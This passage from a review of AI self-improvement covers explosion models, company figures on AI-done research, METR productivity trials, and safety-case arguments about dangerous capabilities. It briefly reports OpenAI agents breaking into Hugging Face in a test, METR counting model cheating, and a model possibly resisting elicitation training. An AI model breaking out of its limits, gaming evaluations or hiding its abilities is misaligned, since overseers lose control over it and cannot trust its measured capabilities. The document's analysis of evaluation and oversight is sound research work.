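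The study also extrapolates far beyond the models it tested. The largest had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, while leading models have many billions. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023, before most of the recent work on training models to reason.

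One of its findings is that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which models the new ones are compared with, which affects every estimate of r that uses a growth rate for algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. The series improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it shows no improvement when compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

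### Data and training time

Developers have already used most of the good text on the internet. Cunningham and colleagues list data among the possible bottlenecks, but note that Ho and colleagues argue most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would ease the shortage. For programming and mathematics, computers can also produce new problems and check the answers.

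The shortage of data is harder to relieve when the data can only come from real-world results. A model that must learn from year-long projects gets at most one round of results a year, however short its training runs become. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which using AI generates the data that makes further automation possible. Even where AI eventually automates everything, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of elapsed time. For example, the share might halve each time the elapsed time doubles, from 50% after one year to 25% after two, 12.5% after four and about 6% after eight. Growth in the model still becomes explosive once people can invest the proceeds in more machines, so slow data is better evidence for a delay than for a permanent barrier.

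### Research tasks AI cannot do

The standard equation measures research labour as a single quantity. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, points out that by this logic enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) replaces this quantity with a large set of tasks, all of them necessary for research.

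AI can do a share α of these tasks, which Tadepalli calls its capability. People do the rest. Efficiency is the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. When efficiency improves, the same chips can run more AI researchers, but those researchers still can't do the remaining tasks. The most research that people and AI can produce together, even with unlimited compute, is

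L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is what the people could produce alone. The elasticity σ (sigma) describes how far plenty of work on some tasks makes up for too little on others. Tadepalli uses 0.61, borrowed from an Epoch AI model of the economy, with a range from 0 to 0.83. At 0.61 the exponent is −2.56. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what people could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
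|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 75% | 4 | 35 | about 3,500 |
| 90% | 10 | 366 | about 760,000 |

With half the tasks automated, people can put twice as much effort into each remaining task. If a shortage on one task holds everything back in proportion, as it does when σ is 0, research output at most doubles. If abundant work elsewhere partly compensates, output can rise up to 5.9 times. In that second case, automating the next 40% of tasks raises the limit by another factor of 62, so the last tasks matter far more than the first. The limit depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research.

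Improving capability alone isn't enough either. If a company's chips can supply nine times as much research labour as its staff, staff and AI together supply ten times what the staff could alone. If AI learns to do 99% of the tasks, the ceiling at σ = 0.61 rises above 130,000, but the company's research still can't grow more than tenfold, because it has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

An explosion in this model therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, similar to r, and both returns must exceed 1. In his baseline for efficiency, what AI can do with a given amount of compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research labour grows by a factor of about 2.4. The resulting return is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, so a fall of about 6%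 would bring it down to the threshold.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and the task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work previously left to people. After removing the part of horizon growth that comes from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

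Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. In 37% only capability did, in 7% only efficiency did, and in 7% neither did. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency exploded, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

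His conclusion that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck depends on a generous measure of capability. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. But an experienced researcher may need only a minute to see that an experiment isn't worth running, and METR's tasks require little of this judgement. If the tasks that resist automation are short and difficult to score, a longer horizon won't make them automatable, and the true return on capability could be far below 3.45.

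The model also leaves out experimental compute, so a compute shortage can't prevent an explosion in its simulations, which is the possibility Whitfill and Wu studied. Its human share never reaches zero, so it doesn't suit a world with fully automated research. And if AI came to choose research directions better than any person, that would appear in the model only as greater efficiency on one task. Leaving out compute makes an explosion look too likely, while the other two limitations could make it look too unlikely.

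Uneven automation might instead produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose half the cost of training comes from steps AI can optimise and half from steps it can't. If AI makes the first half 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls from 100 to 50.5, nearly doubling efficiency. Making that half another 100 times cheaper lowers the total only to about 50.0. Some improvements also have low limits. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

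They expect AI to help most with improvements that take little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new network designs. But in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, one new network design, the transformer, accounted for 72% of the progress, measured in doublings. If future progress is similar, AI could quickly use up the small optimisations, and further progress would then have to wait for an idea that takes a lot of compute to test.

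### Chips and the wider economy

A software explosion has to happen with a fixed number of chips, but over several years the supply can grow. Revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data, and AI can also help design and manufacture the chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of sectors in which research in one makes research in others more productive. In this model, growth explodes if these feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone.

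In a version of Cunningham and colleagues' condition for accelerating growth, the strengths of the feedback loops must add up to more than 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would die out on its own, but if extra spending on chips and data added 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. A developer could get some of this effect by spending its own revenue, long before AI noticeably changed national output.

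In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The simulation shows what recent trends imply if the model is right, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast. But it weakens the case for treating compute as a permanent barrier. An explosion that has to wait for chip factories would be slower and easier to see coming than one inside a company's existing data centres.

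Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the software loop is now. They measured ability on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They think it has been rising, so the loop could become strong enough in the near future. Both numbers are very uncertain.

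Economists who expect a slower outcome emphasise that an economy needs many different tasks done. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Replacing people with machines therefore raises growth, but the tasks people still do are "weak links" that limit it. Davidson and colleagues agree that these bottlenecks matter, but find that growth still explodes if automation advances fast enough. The two sides disagree mainly about how fast the weak links will disappear.

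### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people put too much weight on what happens inside AI companies. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. According to their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a more capable model affects society only through a long chain of causes, and both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. They apply this reasoning even to AI that improves itself.

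"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method, building useful products from it, early use, and the slow changes that let a whole economy benefit, and argues that each stage has its own limits on speed. Factories gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. In a slide presentation, Narayanan cites a 2024 US survey in which about 40% of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. That amount of use would raise labour productivity by less than one percent.

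Slow adoption also slows invention. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers had to find rare situations on real roads, fix the failures and expand gradually. A system that performs well in a laboratory can do badly outside it. A program used in American hospitals to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when University of Michigan researchers checked it in 2021. Hospitals have good reason to adopt such products slowly, and a more intelligent model doesn't shorten a clinical trial.

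This is a strong argument against expecting a superhuman AI researcher to cure most diseases or double the economy within months, but a much weaker one against a software intelligence explosion. AI companies can use a better research model themselves, without waiting for hospitals or car buyers to adopt it, and many of their experiments run entirely on computers. Cunningham and colleagues show how AI progress could accelerate in coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms while its broader economic effects lagged behind, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy for years during such an acceleration.

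*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that adoption is slow and that benchmarks can mislead. It objects to the word "normal" because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That argument is mostly about the size of the effects and gives little reason to think they will arrive quickly.

The claim that risks arise only at deployment has fared worse. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they have always wanted limits outside the model, and that the barriers around the agents failed. But customers and regulators had no slow adoption period in which to step in.

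The economist Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that AI's harms could arrive before its benefits, because an economy speeds up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of its weak links, while an attacker needs to break only one. His example is an AI that surpasses people at software engineering and little else. It would add only a limited amount to growth, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

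## How much of AI research AI now does, 2025 to 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. The figures are high and have risen quickly, but the companies produced most of them internally, often by asking their staff or their own models. The figures also mostly describe how much work AI does, whereas an intelligence explosion depends on how much AI speeds up the research, which is much harder to measure.

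### Anthropic's code and its automation index

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark, reports the best-known number. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, so the true share may be a little higher.

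The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. So Claude's code mostly added to what people were already producing, and its value depends on how useful the extra code was. Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

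In one of Favaro and Clark's examples, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Favaro and Clark list this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so although it was useful, it didn't save Anthropic four years of research.

Anthropic tried to measure research more directly in September, when its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the scale, developed by Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5.

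| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a general instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Everything from finding the problem to putting the solution into use | None |

By Anthropic's estimate, the share of its AI R&D work led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26%. The company had its own models rate the work described in Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. Such records also have gaps. A researcher's decision to drop an idea after glancing at a result may matter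 more than a week of coding, but it may never appear in Slack.

Even if accurate, the 26% figure does not measure how much faster Anthropic is working. If the tasks Claude leads took no human time and everything else took as long as before, staff would get through their work 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

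Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its most-used internal platform at any moment in August. That is more than the thousands of researchers the leading AI companies employ, but far fewer than the millions of expert-level AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate. If each agent contributed as much as a human researcher, Anthropic's progress would have sped up far more than anyone has claimed.

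### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had developed an automated "research intern", as Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports. OpenAI defines this as a system that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company had set this target a year earlier and, by its own measurements, met the deadline. It added that people still set its research priorities.

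The same announcement also reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. If the agents succeeded on 80% of such tasks, for example, they did fewer than 40% without help. How much this matters depends on whether the help was a one-line correction or an afternoon's work. Still, these tasks are much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition of an intern, so its system seems to need a fair amount of supervision.

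OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so part of the increase reflects how little OpenAI had been using before. The growth is good evidence that OpenAI's managers think the agents are worth the compute, but it doesn't show what the agents produced.

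### Research with a score and research without one

AI does best when a computer can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model it develops a program that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

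The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program is, and engineers have already spent years removing waste from the programs they use for large models, so this result doesn't show that Claude can make Anthropic's real training 52 times as fast. Anthropic advises readers to ignore the absolute number and compare models with each other and with people. By that comparison, Claude went from roughly human level to far above it in under a year, but only at one kind of task.

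Anthropic also gave agents a broader problem that is still open in AI safety, which was to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

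The agents designed every experiment themselves, which earlier systems couldn't do. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure their progress. The method they found also didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic sells, so a high score on the small version didn't reliably show that the research had succeeded.

The evidence is mixed on how well AI does research that has no score. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI-generated ideas for AI research got high ratings compared with people's. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in how AI carries out research and in its taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

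Favaro and Clark write that at Anthropic, Claude matches or beats skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose which goals to pursue.

Anthropic also tried to measure whether these gaps are closing. It looked for moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

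Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to people, because it includes only moments when the researcher chose badly. When the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

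### What happened when METR timed developers

Randomized trials are the best way to find out whether AI saves people time, because they don't rely on what people believe. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

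On average, the developers thought AI had made them roughly 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by about as much. This error matters for many of the later figures, because companies often measure the benefits of AI by asking their staff.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new developers 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. METR thinks AI probably helped more than this, and that its usefulness interfered with the trial's ability to measure its effect.

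Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part in METR's study, especially since METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and him twenty. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

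Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI shortens seven of them to nine hours and the other three to one hour. It saves 34% of the total time, but METR measures a saving of only 10% if the developer submits just the seven tasks with small savings. The true effect in the second trial could therefore be much larger than the measured one.

The trials are also weak evidence about AI research at the leading companies, because the developers maintained open-source software and both trials came before models such as Mythos Preview. The trials do show that a capable coding model doesn't necessarily make an expert faster, and they are a strong reason not to take people's estimates of their own productivity at face value.

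### What people say they gain

METR then tried to get better estimates by asking better questions in a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. METR (2026) distinguishes the speed of their work from its value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days, but this adds little value if the chart hardly matters to the project.

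The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. People seem to have moved towards tasks that AI speeds up, many of which they would previously have skipped. Value is the more relevant measure for AI research.

Even these lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

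METR also used records of Claude Code sessions from January 2026 to estimate how much time the tool saved seven of its technical staff. The estimates ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR (2026) treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because a person who finishes some tasks ten times as fast doesn't produce ten times as much value.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, a larger gain than METR's respondents reported. Part of the difference may be real, since Anthropic's staff were using a model that most of METR's respondents did not have. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, likewise notes that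 people answer surveys like this one inaccurately.

### From faster tasks to faster research

A company could use AI to make its programmers much faster without making its research much faster. Suppose a ten-week project includes four weeks of writing code, two of waiting for experiments, two of checking the results and two of deciding what to do next. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the coding takes half a week and the whole project takes six and a half weeks, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Making the coding another eight times as fast would save less than half a week.

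Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic has already run into it, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The staff have also had many more ideas for projects and tools than they can pursue. An organisation can partly adapt, for example by having AI do the first review. Anthropic calculated that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. But people would still have to find the other two thirds, in much more code.

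Favaro and Clark argue that AI could speed up research a great deal even if it never learned to choose good problems. They think most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while major new ideas come years apart. If people spend all their time setting directions, each can direct much more work.

The argument works for routine research, but it probably understates the importance of rare ideas such as the transformer, which accounted for most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

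### The 15% threshold

When Cunningham and colleagues judged the software loop still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no extra staff or compute, they were testing whether three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of ability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last number is the easiest to estimate. They put it at about 6.5, based on the historical relationship between compute and scores, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds roughly 7 points.

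The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, much like r in the software models. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and effort to have been tripling every year, so the return is 1. Each extra point of ability therefore has to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, the 7 points gained from tripling efficiency would make research roughly three times as productive, which is enough to triple efficiency again.

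Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. If switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would be at the threshold.

No company has published that measurement, so Cunningham and colleagues looked at a longer period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They spread the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff poll over those 16 points, which gives a compounded gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

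The table shows the same calculation for other figures, with each treated as if it were the gain in research productivity over the same 16 points.

| Measure | Gain | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median for value | 1.4 times | 2% |
| METR's survey, highest median for value | 2 times | 4% |
| METR's survey, median for speed | 3 times | 7% |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 times | 9% |
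| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer | 8 times | 14% |
| Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 9.4 times | 15% |

All of them fall below the threshold, even the number of lines of code, which isn't considered a fair measure of research, so AI progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration. Another reason to think so is that staff are only one input to research. If they account for a third of it and compute accounts for the rest, making them four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% a point.

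But the threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress for leading models that range from 2.5 to 10 times a year, partly because some cover only initial training and others cover everything. With research effort still tripling, the threshold would be about 18% at 2.5 times a year and about 7% at 10 times a year. The 9% estimate would already exceed the lower threshold. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in compute for coding models suggests that effort has been growing faster lately, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research budget goes to such compute.

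The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the gain from the latest point could be much larger. Suppose the first 8 of the 16 points each made research only 1% more productive. To reach a fourfold gain overall, each of the last 8 would have had to add about 18%, which is above the threshold. If the overall gain was only twofold, each of the last 8 would have added about 8%. Any estimate of whether the loop was already strong enough by the middle of 2026 therefore depends on a staff poll whose result Anthropic itself thinks was too high.

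Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because neither early model was useful for research. More capable models can also take on tasks that earlier ones could not do at all. The gain could eventually fall again if AI does the remaining tasks badly, or if researchers run short of compute for experiments.

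A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. With a gain of 9% a point, every 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further improvement of about 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3% including the initial 1%. In this model, algorithms would eventually improve more than twice as fast as they would from growth in staff and compute without AI's help. Unlike in an explosion, they would stop improving at that rate if staff and compute stopped growing. METR similarly thought Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it.

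### Whether the pace has already doubled

Instead of estimating productivity, one could check whether the companies are making faster progress. Anthropic says it has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but according to METR, its benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Both can be true, because scores can also rise faster when a company buys more compute, hires more people or finds a better training method without AI's help. Nobody has published a good way to separate these causes.

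METR has had a closer look at this than any other outside group. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it examined confidential company data. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk. It added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

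METR also reviewed what Anthropic wrote in August about the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the level Anthropic set as an early warning. METR is an independent evaluator and had unusual access. If it can't tell whether a company has passed its own warning level, outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell from published figures.

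The evidence from OpenAI is less dramatic. Naam reads it as showing that the length of real tasks OpenAI staff could reliably hand to AI grew only slowly between June and October 2026. If AI is mostly doing more short tasks, the amount of code and the number of agents could keep rising without bringing a fully automated researcher much closer.

People inside the companies have more information, but they draw rather different conclusions. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. In October 2025, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought superintelligence might be less than a decade away, and OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated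 AI researcher that could carry out larger projects by itself.

Amodei's claim is the easiest to accept, because it requires only that AI help to build better AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that this has been going on for years, with researchers using each generation of models to write code for the next. He thought that attempts to have models improve AI systems on their own had so far brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where some experts similarly saw AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

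Clark's forecast requires much more. A model that fully trains its successor has to decide what to build as well as build it, and he and Favaro write in their article that choosing goals is Claude's main weakness. His best evidence is how quickly other weaknesses have disappeared. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, although another copy of Claude judged the results.

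Outside forecasters were more cautious about a related question. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster at 8%. Similar panels had badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. That is a reason to raise these estimates, but olympiad problems have answers that someone can check. Clark predicts that AI will succeed at work in which Anthropic, as of August 2026, had not found any area that Claude could handle alone.

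## Testing for dangerous abilities and ruling them out, 2023 to 2026

The largest AI developers now make a narrower claim than Andrew Ng did when he compared evil AI to overpopulation on Mars. Other people can at least partly check their claim, whereas Ng did not say what result would prove him wrong. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that all three define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger security and tighter controls on release.

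OpenAI's framework covers risks including cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. It requires OpenAI to test models before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its two most important levels are High and, above it, Critical. For OpenAI, calling a model "far from dangerous" has therefore come to mean that it is well below one of these levels in a particular field, a claim that a test can disprove.

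Governments have mostly used compute instead. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. Compute is easy to count but only a rough guide to ability. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language modelling, a developer can match a model trained with 10^25 operations three years later using less than a twentieth of the compute, which is far below the European threshold.

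A capability threshold also covers only dangers that someone has defined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards, but for which it could not yet say where the threshold should be.

### How to argue that a model can't do something

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make about an AI system. The first is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, and it is the only one that concerns the distance to dangerous capabilities. The others are that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, that the system would reliably not cause one even if it could, and that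 AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge it safe.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument for cyberattack. Together with the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues add, it has five steps:

1. Name the harm.
2. Choose tasks that are easier than the harm, or that anyone causing it would have to complete on the way.
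3. Get the model's full ability to show on those tasks.
4. Show that it still fails, and by a margin.
5. Show that the margin will last until the next test.

Goemans and colleagues describe each harm as a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a model helps someone with no technical training find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. They start with the harms that are easiest to cause, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

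Evaluators test hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. A computer can score these immediately, but interpreting the scores requires giving the same exercises to novices and apprentices, and volunteers in a study may be less determined than criminals. Evaluators may also be tempted to pick tasks that the model does badly on, since a low score lets the company release its product.

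In the third step, called elicitation, evaluators try many prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on worked solutions. Clymer and colleagues considered this last method the gold standard, because a model that still fails after training on the answers probably lacks the ability. They also warn that there may be too few solutions to learn from, the training may not work, or the model may be able to do the task by a different method from the one the solutions demonstrate. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training. Goemans and colleagues add that a government with a private collection of software flaws could train the model on better examples than any evaluator has.

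Developers can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so Goemans and colleagues rely on watching how people use the model after release and being ready to take it offline. They point out that a developer loses money by withdrawing its product, and that the harm could happen faster than the developer can respond. A fast takeoff would make this second problem much worse.

Clymer and colleagues also point out that their template treats each claim as either true or false, although a developer would be more sure of some than of others. The standard argument in *Safety Cases* rests on six claims. If each is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, there is a 74% chance that all six are true. A model may be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness is flawed, so the remaining 26% is not the chance of a catastrophe. But an argument with a 26% chance of containing a false claim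 can't by itself show that the risk is as low as 0.1%, the level they give as an example of acceptable risk.

### How long a margin lasts

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is easy to rule out because it could barely write a coherent page, and no prompt or added tool could have made it dangerous. For a stronger model, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a series of easier versions of the dangerous task and measuring how far the hardest one the model can do falls short of causing the harm.

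Suppose evaluators decide that a model becomes dangerous at a 50% time horizon of 32 hours. They test a model and measure 4 hours, which is three doublings short. Suppose also that they elicited the model's ability badly, and its true horizon is 12 hours.

| Time for the horizon to double | Months until 32 hours, starting from 4 hours | Months until 32 hours, starting from 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
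| 7 months | 21 | 10 |
| 4 months | 12 | 6 |
| 89 days | 9 | 4 |

If the company tests its newest models every six months, a true 4-hour horizon is safe at all three rates, but a true 12-hour horizon is safe only at the slowest. The margin runs out just before the next test at a doubling time of four months, and about two months before the test at 89 days. A threefold error is not large compared with the range of METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, where the highest was 24 times the lowest, depending on how METR counted cheating. The 32-hour danger level is also invented, and nobody has established the real level for any harm.

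The growth rate is about as uncertain as the starting point. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, tracks the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The new estimate would have cut a developer's margin of three doublings from 24 months to 14, without any change in the model.

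Even the second estimate soon proved too slow. AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or nearly five doublings, which would take about 23 months at the February rate. But within eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, and a different model may have been the best at cyberattack in autumn 2025, which would mean the leap was smaller than it looks, but the error is still large for a method meant to estimate how many months are left.

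Retesting only at each new release isn't enough. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview did noticeably better than the one it had tested shortly before, although both had the same name. The problem is worse when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because anyone can then train the model further and nobody can recall it. The margin therefore has to cover every improvement that users will ever make.

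### Cyberattack

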